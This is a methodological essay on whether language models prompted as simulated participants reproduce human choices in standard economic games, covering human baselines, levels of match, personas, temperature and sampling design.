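# Testing whether simulated participants make the same strategic choices as people

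## What simulated participants are and how people play the standard games

A simulated participant is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that a researcher prompts to take part in an experiment as if it were a human subject. Most of these experiments come from experimental economics, where people play short games for real money. They split a sum with a stranger, hand money to someone who may keep it, or choose how much to put into a common pot. Economists have run the same few games for decades and know a good deal about how people play them, so the games are a natural first test. A model meant to replace people in new experiments should at least choose as people do in these games.

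*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) contains one of the early prompts of this kind. In it, Mr. Wagner has $10 to share with Ms. Huang. He takes $6 for himself and offers her $4, and if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. The prompt ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model completes the sentence with one word, "accept" or "reject", which counts as her choice. The researchers swapped names to make 10,000 pairs of players and tested the pairs on all eleven whole-dollar offers from $0 to $10. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, they could read off the chance of acceptance directly instead of collecting replies one at a time.

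They called this a Turing Experiment, after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for one person. A Turing Experiment instead requires a model to reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample of subjects. Their definition also requires that the model has not been exposed to earlier data from the experiment, which they admit is hard to enforce when somebody else has trained the model on much of the internet.

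Around the same time, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) nicknamed the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. Economists deduce what *Homo economicus* will do from the budget and preferences they give it, and researchers can likewise give a language model a budget and preferences in plain words and observe its output. The first draft used versions of GPT-3, and Horton and colleagues have since rerun the work on newer models in minutes and for very little money. They think the most obvious use is piloting studies, which includes trying out wordings, exploring many parameter values and estimating how many human subjects the real study will need. A model also has no memory of earlier runs unless the researcher supplies it, so the same simulated person can face every version of a question, whereas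 a human subject would soon notice the manipulation. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds that researchers could run experiments that would be unethical with people and set the age, politics or risk tolerance of the subject pool at will. All of these uses depend on the model's choices resembling people's, and Horton and colleagues say that simulated results still need confirmation from human data.

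### Bargaining, trust and cooperation

Game theory makes a prediction for each of the standard games. A strategy is a full plan covering every situation the game can reach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The predictions below also assume that players care only about their own money.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. The game has many other Nash equilibria. For example, if the sum is $10 and the responder plans to reject anything under $5, the proposer does best to offer $5, and neither gains by changing plans alone. Economists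 discard that equilibrium because the threat is not credible. A responder offered $1 would lose a dollar by rejecting the offer. Backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last move, therefore leaves the smallest offer as the prediction.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that human proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, while responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers varied widely between studies. One study with 21 participants in Peru had an average of 26%, and one with 11 participants in Japan had 51%. The size of the stakes explains little of this variation, since going from the smallest sum to the largest, relative to national income, lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points. Responders are also less willing to accept in experiments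 where they state in advance the lowest offer they would take, a procedure that lets the researcher learn their strategy and not just one reply.

The **dictator game** is the ultimatum game without the responder's right to refuse. One player divides the money and the other must accept the division, so the dictator is predicted to keep everything. In Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, dictators gave away 28.3% on average, and 64% gave something. A later re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann upheld these results with one important exception. It found that giving falls when the rules also allow dictators to take money from the other player. *Social preferences across different populations*, a conference paper that Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues later published in a journal (2021), compares the two games using matching criteria. The mean offer was 41.5% over 96 ultimatum results and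 25.3% over 144 dictator results.

In the **trust game**, one player, the trustor, has $10 and may send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee then returns as much as she likes. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who expects selfishness sends nothing. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran the game in 1995, 30 of 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collects 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount sent depends, among other things, on whether the experimenter pays everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the participant plays against a simulated counterpart.

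**Public goods games** extend the problem to a group. Suppose four people each hold 20 tokens. Every token they put into a common pot grows to 1.6 tokens, and the pot is then split equally among all four, so each member gets back 0.4, including the person who contributed the token. Each token contributed therefore costs its owner 0.6 tokens, and in equilibrium nobody contributes and everybody ends with 20. If all four contributed everything, each would end with 32. Human groups typically begin by contributing between 40% and 60% of what they hold. Contributions then decline from round to round, until about 70% of players give nothing in the last round.

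Those averages combine people with different habits. Some are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when the others have contributed more, but they do not all follow the same rule. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) let the return on contributions differ between players. About 17% of the conditional cooperators raised their contributions when their own return was high and cut them when it was low. Another 27% changed their contributions in response to only one of the two returns, and 25% changed them in the same direction in both cases.

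The **prisoner's dilemma** presents much the same conflict with two players and two options. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports a human cooperation rate of 37% in the one-shot game, taken from a 2023 comparison in which Brookins and DeBacker found 65% for GPT-3.5. This human figure is less well supported than those for the other games because it comes from a single comparison. Cooperation also varies with the payoffs, so 37% is not a fixed human rate.

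### The beauty contest and level-k reasoning

In the **beauty contest**, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so no higher guess makes sense. If everyone sees this, the average itself cannot exceed 66.7, so no guess above 44.4 makes sense. Each repetition of this reasoning lowers the limit by a third, leaving only 0. This is the Nash equilibrium because when everyone else chooses 0, anyone who picks a higher number loses.

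Level-k reasoning, a model of limited foresight, puts a few steps in place of the endless regress. A level-0 player is naive and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player responds best to level-0 players and guesses two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses about 22. In general, if the group is large enough that one guess hardly moves the average, a level-k player chooses

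50 × (2/3)^k

which is about 15 at level 3 and does not drop below 1 until level 10. Liang describes a close relative, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Someone who thinks half the group is at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses about 28.

First-time players usually produce averages somewhere in the thirties, so most of them seem to stop after a step or two. They are not being foolish. In a group that averages 36 the winning number is 24, and a player who has worked out the equilibrium and chooses 0 loses to one who stopped early. (The 11-20 money request game, in which players ask for a sum in that range and earn a bonus for asking exactly one less than their opponent, builds on the same steps.)

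People miss the equilibrium in all six games, but the evidence so far does not show that models miss it in a uniform way, such as by being consistently more rational than people. Teo lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models with people, many of them on models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the beauty contest, the models chose closer to equilibrium than people had. In the dictator game and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 was fairer and more cooperative than people, and so further from equilibrium. Teo's theory is that a model reproduces the textbook solution of a well-known game, while people deviate from it because their powers of computation are limited. The dictator and prisoner's dilemma results seem to me hard to reconcile with this theory, because the textbook solutions are to give nothing and to defect.

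 A researcher therefore cannot work out from theory which way a model will err, and needs human data for the particular game.

### Four levels of match

Simulated choices can match such data on the average choice, the spread of choices around that average, the decision rule (how a player's next choice depends on the incentives and on what has happened so far), and the reasoning behind the rule. A match on one of these does not imply a match on the next.

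Even the average human choice is hard to reproduce. Aher and colleagues tried their ultimatum prompt on five OpenAI models, and only the largest, text-davinci-002 from 2022, came close to human acceptance rates. It almost always accepted offers of half the money or more and rarely accepted offers of a tenth or less. The smaller models hardly responded to the size of the offer: two accepted nearly everything, one rejected nearly everything, and one accepted an offer of $0 about 60% of the time. The problem persists in newer models. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model simple dictator games in which people had chosen between two fixed splits. Without a persona (a description of the person to play), the models chose quite differently from the human subjects, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training data. Llama leaned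 towards selfish splits, and the other three leaned towards splits with the larger total.

A model can also match the average human choice with a distribution of choices that no human group would produce. In the dictator game, a model that gave away 28% every time would match Engel's average but would never give nothing, as 36% of people do. Liang reports a similar result from Mei and colleagues (2024), who ran OpenAI's chat models through several standard games and found that the answers varied far less than people's did. Human choices formed several distinct peaks, a sign of subgroups with different habits, while the models' choices usually formed one.

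Simulated players can also match the spread of human choices without following the same decision rule. Randomly shuffling the contributions in a human public goods experiment among all players in all groups, within each round, preserves every round's average and exact distribution, including the decline towards zero. But it removes the link between what a player gives and what her group gave before, and so all evidence of conditional cooperation. A model could generate data like the shuffled records and pass any test applied to one round at a time, yet mislead a researcher who wanted to know what happens when one member of a group stops contributing. Conversely, a simulated player can respond to others just as a conditional cooperator does and still give five tokens too many in every round.

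The ultimatum game results show a milder form of the same problem. Averaged over all the names, text-davinci-002 accepted offers at rates similar to people's. But when the results are split by title, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20% of the time. Human experiments have repeatedly found gender differences, but not consistent ones, so the match in average acceptance rates is not evidence that people respond to the other player's gender in this way.

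Reasoning is the hardest level to reach, because different motives can lead to the same choice. A proposer may offer 40% because she thinks it is fair, or because she fears the responder will reject a lower offer. The dictator game separates these motives because the recipient cannot reject the offer. *Social preferences across different populations* uses it to compare richer and poorer countries. For the most developed country in the data, its statistical model predicts an offer of 38.3% in the ultimatum game and 20.6% in the dictator game. For the least developed, the figures are 42.5% and 36.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The comparison shows that people who make similar ultimatum offers can give very different amounts in the dictator game, though it draws on separate studies, and other differences between them may contribute to the result.

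Two simulated participants may both guess 33 in the beauty contest for different reasons. One may take two thirds of 50, while the other may repeat a number that often appears in print next to a description of the game. If the researcher changes the target from two thirds of the average to half, the first will guess 25, but the second may well still guess 33.

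## Stating the claim and choosing the human data

The difference between those two participants matters for some purposes and not for others. A researcher could use either one to check that the instructions of a beauty contest make sense, but only the first to predict guesses under a new target. The researcher has to decide the purpose of the simulation first, because it determines which of the four levels of match (average, spread, decision rule, reasoning) the simulation needs, and so what kind of human data can test it.

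### What each purpose requires

Piloting requires the least agreement with human data. If a simulated participant misreads the payoff table, the researcher can rewrite the table without consulting any human data. But piloting often includes working out how many people the real study needs, and for that the model must match the spread of human choices as well as the average. The usual measure of an effect here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a two-group experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. If a model gets the difference between the averages right but its choices have half the standard deviation of people's, its d is twice the human value, and the researcher recruits a quarter of the people the study needs.

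Predicting the direction of an effect requires only that two averages be in the right order. A model that offers 60% in the ultimatum game and 50% in the dictator game is far from people in both, yet it correctly predicts that offers are higher when the responder can refuse. This test is easy to overrate, because a model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will also find the real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 replication by Cui, Li and Zhou of 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A claim about direction therefore needs human data that include some null results.

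Estimating the size of an effect requires both averages to be right, or at least wrong by the same amount. If the researcher reports the size as d, the model's standard deviation also has to match the human one. For example, a human difference of 16 percentage points with a standard deviation of 20 gives d = 0.8, but a model with the same difference and a standard deviation of 8 gives d = 2.

To explain people's behaviour, a simulation must match at least their decision rule. To support a claim about motives, such as that proposers offer 40% because they fear rejection, it must also match their reasoning. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes functional equivalence, where the outputs agree, from mechanistic equivalence, where the processes behind them agree. One of the fallacies it lists is treating functional equivalence as an explanation.

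### Why one match does not carry over to the next experiment

Researchers combine simulated and human data in two orders. In one, called "validate-then-simulate", they compare the model with people in one experiment, find good agreement, and then use the model alone in related experiments. Hullman and colleagues give the example of Xie and colleagues (2024), who studied trust games and argued that models which reproduce the main human effects can be used to study human trust more broadly. This approach is attractive because the related experiments may involve people who are hard to recruit or who lived in the past.

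The first comparison tests the model only on the first experiment. If descriptions of that experiment were in the training data and descriptions of the next one were not, the agreement may have come from memorization. Hullman and colleagues point to a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which compared their predictions on new scenarios. We also tend to generalize from one good performance, as we reasonably can with people. A person who understands the trust game with $10 will understand it with $20 and in different words. The same inference is much weaker for models, which can make mistakes after a minor rephrasing.

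Even small errors can distort a comparison if they differ between the conditions being compared. If a model offers 5 points too much in the ultimatum game and 5 points too little in the dictator game, its average offer across the two games is right, but it overstates the difference between them by 10 points. A researcher who validated only the average would miss this error.

A researcher can support a limited generalization by listing a finite family of games in advance, for example by varying the number of players and the endowment, and then collecting human data for a random sample of them. Manning and Horton (2025) did this, using one part of the sample to choose their prompts and another to measure accuracy. The result estimates how well the model predicts people across the listed family, but not in games outside it.

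"Simulate-then-validate" reverses the order. The researcher simulates many possible designs, picks the promising ones and runs those with people. A wrong simulation then leads to a wasted study instead of a false conclusion, which is why Hullman and colleagues consider this the less risky use. It can still waste many studies. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate designs would work on people. At the highest rates in Cui and colleagues' replication, the model would select about 8 of those 10, along with about 75 (83%) of the 90 that would not work. About one in ten of the selected designs would work, the same proportion as before screening. The 83% is a worst case, and some effects that were not significant in people may be real, so screening should usually do better than this. Simulations are most likely to get small effects wrong. In another study by Manning and colleagues (2024), they predicted the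 sign of 10 out of 12 effects, and both misses were among the smaller ones. Researchers also won't discover which designs the model wrongly rejected, because they never run those with people.

### What the human data must contain

Both orders end in a comparison with people, and its quality depends on the human data. The best baseline is a dataset of individual choices. Published averages are enough to test a claim about averages, and they are often the only data still available. Oosterbeek and colleagues, whose meta-analysis is the source of the familiar 40% figure for ultimatum offers, call averages "a crude summary" and regret that most studies did not report how widely offers varied.

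Two groups can make nearly the same average offer but differ in their most common offers and how often they reject them. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), a study of small-scale societies, reports that the Au of Papua New Guinea offered 43% on average in the ultimatum game and the Achuar of Ecuador 42%. But the most common offer was 30% among the Au and 50% among the Achuar, and Au responders rejected 8 of 30 offers while Achuar responders rejected none of 16. A model that offered 42% on average would match both groups' averages, but we couldn't tell from this which group it resembled. To test a claim about decision rules, the data must show every choice, which player made it, in which round, and what the other players had done before.

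A range from a textbook chapter is a worse benchmark than an average. Henrich and colleagues describe the typical distribution of student contributions in public goods games as U-shaped, with the highest peak at contributing nothing and a second at contributing everything. A program that picks its contributions at random has no such peaks, but its average of 50% still falls within the 40% to 60% range. The range also comes without a sample size, so a researcher whose model averages 38% cannot tell whether it missed by more than chance.

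Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the true effect size (d) is 1 and an experiment has 25 people in each group, the estimate will fall between about 0.4 and 1.6 in 95% of repetitions. Two samples from the same population can therefore differ considerably. This variation is the noise floor, and a model should not have to match one sample more closely than a second sample would. The problem is worse for subgroups because they are smaller. In Henrich and colleagues' table, the Au reject 100% of offers of a fifth or less, but only one Au proposer made such an offer.

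The people should also have played for real money. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the ultimatum and dictator games with and without pay. The results of both games replicated with pay, and doubling the sum made no difference, but the ultimatum result did not replicate without pay. A model earns nothing in either case, but its choices should be compared with the paid ones because most claims are about what people do when money is at stake.

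A result that replicates under one set of instructions may not hold under another. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that 79% of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators gave something when they had $10 to divide, and 20% gave half. In a different experiment, Hoffman and colleagues had dictators divide $10 using envelopes, so that even the experimenter could not know who gave what. Two thirds gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of this anonymity in their own experiment and think differences in the written instructions are the more plausible cause. Whichever explanation is right, "the dictator game" is not specific enough to serve as a baseline, so the researcher needs the original instructions along with the data.

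### How much larger are ultimatum offers than dictator offers?

The well-known gap between ultimatum and dictator offers involves all of these problems. In *Validated behavioral hypotheses as a lens for evaluating participant simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) include this effect in HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark they built from 12 published human studies. They list it as d = 1.576 in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment and, as supporting evidence, give d ≈ 0.40 from Oosterbeek and colleagues, d ≈ 0.39 from Henrich and colleagues, and h = 1.12 from Engel's dictator game meta-analysis. The measure h is similar to d but compares two proportions.

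The choice of 1.576 or 0.4 as the human effect size would determine whether many models pass. Liu and colleagues treat a simulated effect as too weak if it is below half the human value and too strong if it is above twice that value. By that rule, a model with d = 0.7 is too weak if the human value is 1.576 but acceptable if it is 0.4. A model with d = 1.5 nearly matches a human value of 1.576 but is too strong if the human value is 0.4, because its effect is almost four times as large.

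But the sources do not support 0.4 as an effect size. Oosterbeek and colleagues studied only ultimatum games, so their data cannot yield a difference between the two games. They report an average offer of 40.4%. The average offers of the 18 groups in Henrich and colleagues' ultimatum table have a mean of 39.3%. The formula for h gives 1.12 when it compares the 28.3% that Engel's dictators gave away with zero. All three numbers therefore appear to be shares of the money, or a conversion of one, entered by mistake in a column of effect sizes. The mistake should not affect the benchmark's scores, which rest on the original experiment, but a researcher who took 0.4 from the table as the human effect would be testing models against what is probably an average offer.

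*Social preferences across different populations* gives a better estimate. Its averages for the two games, 41.5% and 25.3%, differ by 16.2 points, which would be d = 0.8 if the standard deviation were 20 points. The standard deviation cannot be much larger than that. If nobody offered more than half, averages like these would allow at most about 22 points, and d would be at least 0.7. Some people do offer more than half, so the maximum is a little higher. But for d to be as low as 0.4, the standard deviation would have to be about 40 points, which is close to what we would see if everyone gave either everything or nothing. The later evidence therefore suggests an effect about half the size of the one the original experiment found, rather than a quarter.

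### Whose choices count as human

Even 0.8 is an average over populations that differ. The same meta-analysis predicts a gap between the two games of 17.7 points for the most developed country in its data and 6.0 points for the least developed. With a standard deviation of 20 points, those gaps correspond to d of about 0.9 and 0.3. A model with d = 0.9 would match people in the first country and exaggerate the effect threefold in the second.

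Most of the human data come from a narrow group. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection, 28 of the 75 ultimatum results are from the United States, and 64% come mainly from students of economics or business. Almost two thirds do not give the year of the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether behaviour has changed over time. Results from one city also do not represent the whole country. Roth and colleagues (1991) found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but Buchan and colleagues (1999) found the reverse.

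Students in different countries still resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) point out in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that experiments on students cannot show whether uniform results reflect human nature or just the limited variety of students. To find out, they ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies, using the same protocols everywhere and stakes worth a day or two's wages, and first reported the results in 2001. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

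Responders differed even more. In industrial societies, people reject offers below 20% about half the time. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were 30% or less. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above 50% about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. A model that had learned from data on students that people reject offers because they are too small would wrongly predict that the Au and the Gnau accept large offers, and would be wrong about why they reject them.

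In these results, two features of a society, how much its people gain from working together and how much they rely on markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between groups. This relationship is strong but based on fewer than twenty groups. Sex, age and relative wealth did not significantly predict what individuals offered. So there is little reason to expect a model that plays like an American student to play like a Machiguenga farmer just because a persona changes its age, sex and income. The persona would have to convey how the society works, and testing whether it did would require data from that society.

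### Fixing the claim in advance

A researcher who sees the results first can always find a human study that agrees with them. Writing down the claim beforehand prevents this, provided that the human data are good enough to test it. Suppose the claim is about the ultimatum–dictator difference among American students, and the researcher will tolerate an error of 5 percentage points. That is strict enough to be informative, because it is less than half the distance between the 17.7 and 6.0 points predicted for the most and least developed countries. With 100 people in each game and a standard deviation of 20 points, the human difference itself is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so no model could demonstrate a match. With 400 in each game the uncertainty falls to about 2.8 points, and a good model can pass. The claim might then read:

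The population is students at US universities in 2026. They play one anonymous round of either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, dividing $10 of real money. We measure the average ultimatum offer minus the average dictator offer, in percentage points. The human baseline is the individual offers of 400 students in each game. We have recorded the model, its version and its prompt, and the simulated participants receive the same instructions as the students. We claim that the simulated difference is within 5 points of the human difference. The claim fails if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two differences extends beyond 5 points in either direction, even if only because we ran too few participants. We make no claim about other countries, other games, the spread of offers or the reasons behind them.

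## Rebuilding the experiment so that a model can take part

To test whether simulated participants make the same choices as students, the researcher has to give both the same instructions. But students in a laboratory also know that they face another person, remember the previous round and answer by clicking a button. The researcher has to turn all of this into text and software. There are usually several defensible ways to do so, and they can give very different results.

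### The instructions

The original wording is the default because the human results depend on it. If a researcher paraphrases the instructions and the model's choices differ from people's, either the model or the paraphrase could be responsible. The main argument for a paraphrase is that the model may recognize the original text from its training data. A researcher who decides beforehand which version counts can run both to see whether the wording matters.

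*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) closely follows a human experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). Its participants had chosen between blue and yellow for 100 rounds, so the models got the same colours and points, and the prompt never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma. But the prompt also told the model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", so we can't tell whether a model plays imperfectly because of the game or because of the instruction to act as someone with limited ability.

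The scale of the payoffs can also affect how a model plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with all payoffs multiplied by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. In theory, this shouldn't affect play, because the incentives keep their relative sizes. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the constant, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. The experiment also ran in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximize a reward. This mistake is easy to make in translation, and it means the differences between languages may not be due to language alone.

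A model may also infer more from a change than the researcher intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model apparently inferred that competitors' prices had changed too, and at first its simulated customers bought more as the price rose. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt prevents this, but it also draws attention to them.

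### Personas

Without a persona, every simulated participant is the same. This setup is a fair test of the model's default behaviour, and as in most laboratory experiments, nobody tells the subjects who they are. A persona is supposed to supply the differences between people, but it may simply act as an instruction on how to play.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players split, each gets 3 points. If both steal, each gets 1. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In each of 15 rounds, both players said something in European Portuguese and then chose simultaneously. Each persona played one session on each of four small open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) at each of two temperatures, for a total of 160 sessions.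 The opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini, with a fixed prompt that gave it no strategy.

Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The choices depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied more. When Leon and colleagues grouped the personas by personality, the "prosocial" and "principled" groups cooperated most consistently, and the "analytical" group exploited the opponent most often.

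These group differences are weak evidence about personality. The analytical group has only two personas, one of whom loves risk, and the principled group includes a woman who always wants to be ahead. The study ran only one session for each combination of persona, model and temperature, so we don't know how much the results would vary between sessions. Many of the descriptions also come close to stating a strategy. For example, one persona is an idealist who refuses to exploit anyone even at personal cost, so if he splits, the model has followed an instruction. The study also has no human data yet, though sessions with people are planned.

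A persona can have the opposite of its intended effect. Han and colleagues gave each agent one line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When some payoffs were above 1, the cooperative line raised cooperation by 22 percentage points in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 68 points in Qwen3 235B. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. But that would not explain why the effect changes with the size of the payoffs, and Han and colleagues leave the cause open.

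The layout of a persona can matter as much as its content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described a player who wants to maximize their long-term payoff, once in plain prose and once as a list with the same meaning. Two GPT-5.2 agents playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the list. Across prose, list and table layouts, the largest difference in cooperation was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even without human data, it is clear that 98% and 23% can't both be close to the human rate, and a researcher who tried only one layout would miss the discrepancy. HumanStudy-Bench compares four ways of describing the participant for a similar reason, and choices in the 11-20 game also shift with the language and role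 in the prompt.

### Opponents, information and memory

One model can write both players' moves, or each player can be a separate agent with its own conversation. A single model is cheaper, but it writes the responder's reply with the proposer's reasoning already in its context, and in a simultaneous game it picks the second move with the first in its context. Separate agents avoid this problem, and Sreedhar and Chilton found that such agents also played the ultimatum game more like people do.

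Separate agents can still leak information. In the split-or-steal game, agents running on Ministral often ended their spoken message with their decision, before the opponent had chosen. A researcher should therefore read some complete transcripts and check what each agent could see when it chose.

The prompt also needs to give the agents the same information about their opponent that human subjects have. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the prompt says that the other agent is another model-driven player with the same prompt framing. That is fine for studying models, but human subjects usually know that they face a person, and people in trust games send different amounts to a simulated counterpart than to a human one.

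The size of the effect also depends on the actual opponent. Against four simple programs (one always cooperated, one always defected, one copied the last move and one chose at random), the change from prose to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the same change moved it by 75 points, since each agent's move becomes part of the history the other reacts to. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek. A test against a fixed program therefore does not show how a simulated group will behave. Such a test is still useful when the human subjects faced the same program, or when the researcher wants to see how a player responds to a known sequence of moves.

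Since a model has no memory of its own, the researcher has to decide what goes into its prompt after each round. The prompt should contain whatever the human subjects could see or remember, and should give the number of rounds remaining only if they knew it. The format of this history seems to matter less than the persona's layout. Ye and colleagues compared tables with prose, with and without summary statistics, and GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by at most 6 points. The largest difference was 14 points, for Gemini, and it was not statistically significant.

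In Gao and Raffo's results, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Phi Mini MoE, a small Microsoft model, cooperated less with a fixed partner (28.0%) than with changing partners (50.0%). Averaging the two conditions would hide this mismatch, because the model's 39% is close to the human 42%. The way the experiment was rebuilt may partly explain the mismatch. In the changing-partner condition, the agent with a memory always played against an agent without one, whereas the human participants all remembered their earlier partners.

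### One choice or a full strategy

If the human responders saw one offer and accepted or rejected it, the model should do the same. If they stated the lowest offer they would take, the model should state one too. The ultimatum meta-analysis found that people are less willing to accept under the second procedure, so using one procedure for people and the other for the model creates a difference unrelated to the model.

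A claim about strategies requires all the answers to come from the same simulated participant, either in one conversation or with the earlier answers in the prompt. Asking about every offer in a separate conversation is easy and yields a complete curve of acceptance rates, but the curve describes the model's average behaviour rather than any participant's strategy. The model may accept $2 in one conversation and reject $3 in another without any single participant contradicting himself. The form of the reply is another choice to record. Gao and Raffo allowed only a single letter, while Ye and colleagues asked for an action followed by a short reason.

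### Temperature

The temperature setting reshapes the model's next-word probabilities before the program draws a word from them. Each probability p becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches 0 the likeliest word always wins. Suppose a model accepts an offer with probability 80%. At T = 0.5 it accepts 94% of the time, and at T = 2 only 67%. So temperature changes the average as well as the spread.

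This is a reason to use T = 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities, or to read those probabilities directly, as Aher and colleagues did. A low temperature makes results easier to reproduce but overrepresents the model's most likely choices. Some reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting instead of a temperature. Raising the temperature until the spread of choices looks human is a mistake, because the added spread is random noise, while most of the spread in human data comes from differences between people.

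### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 people

About 36% of people give nothing in the dictator game. Suppose a model without a persona also gives nothing in 36% of runs. If 1,000 people play twice and are consistent, about 360 will give nothing both times. If we run the model twice for each of 1,000 simulated participants, only about 130 will (36% of 36%), because each run is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. The two datasets match on any single round, but only the human data reflects stable differences between participants. The same problem affects every correlation between games.

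It also affects the margin of error. Suppose a researcher uses m personas with r runs each. If B is the variance between the personas' average offers and W is the variance between runs of one persona, the variance of the overall average is

B/m + W/(m × r)

Suppose the personas' averages have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and repeated runs of one persona have a standard deviation of 5. The average of 1,000 runs of a single persona has a standard error of 0.16 points as an estimate for that persona, but 15 points as an estimate for the whole population of personas, because another persona could have given a very different average. With 100 personas and 10 runs each, the standard error for the population is 1.5 points, and with 1,000 personas and one run each it is 0.5. A researcher who wants to represent a population should therefore add personas before adding runs. A few repeated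 runs of each persona are still useful because they make it possible to estimate B and W separately. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts, which is that with one output per prompt, random variation can be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

In games with several players, the sample size is the number of independent groups. Han and colleagues recorded 200,000 decisions but resampled whole pairs in their main analysis, because two agents who play each other for ten rounds influence each other's choices. Ye and colleagues also counted each ten-round game as one observation, and ran 30 games per condition.

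More personas make the average more precise, but they don't guarantee that simulated answers will vary as much as people's do. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to 27 items from the World Values Survey kept only about 24% of the variance in people's answers, so their standard deviation was about half as large. This may be because a model given a respondent's background answers with what it assumes about the country, as the title of another survey comparison suggests (*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, 2026). Lin makes a related point about the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is accurate because people err independently. Aher and colleagues could not reproduce this effect because their simulated participants behaved as if they all drew on the same knowledge.

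### Refusals and invalid answers

Models sometimes refuse to play or reply with something other than an allowed choice. Gao and Raffo repeated the question until they got a valid letter. Han and colleagues asked up to three times and recorded a defection if no reply was valid. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, allowed one retry before recording a defection.

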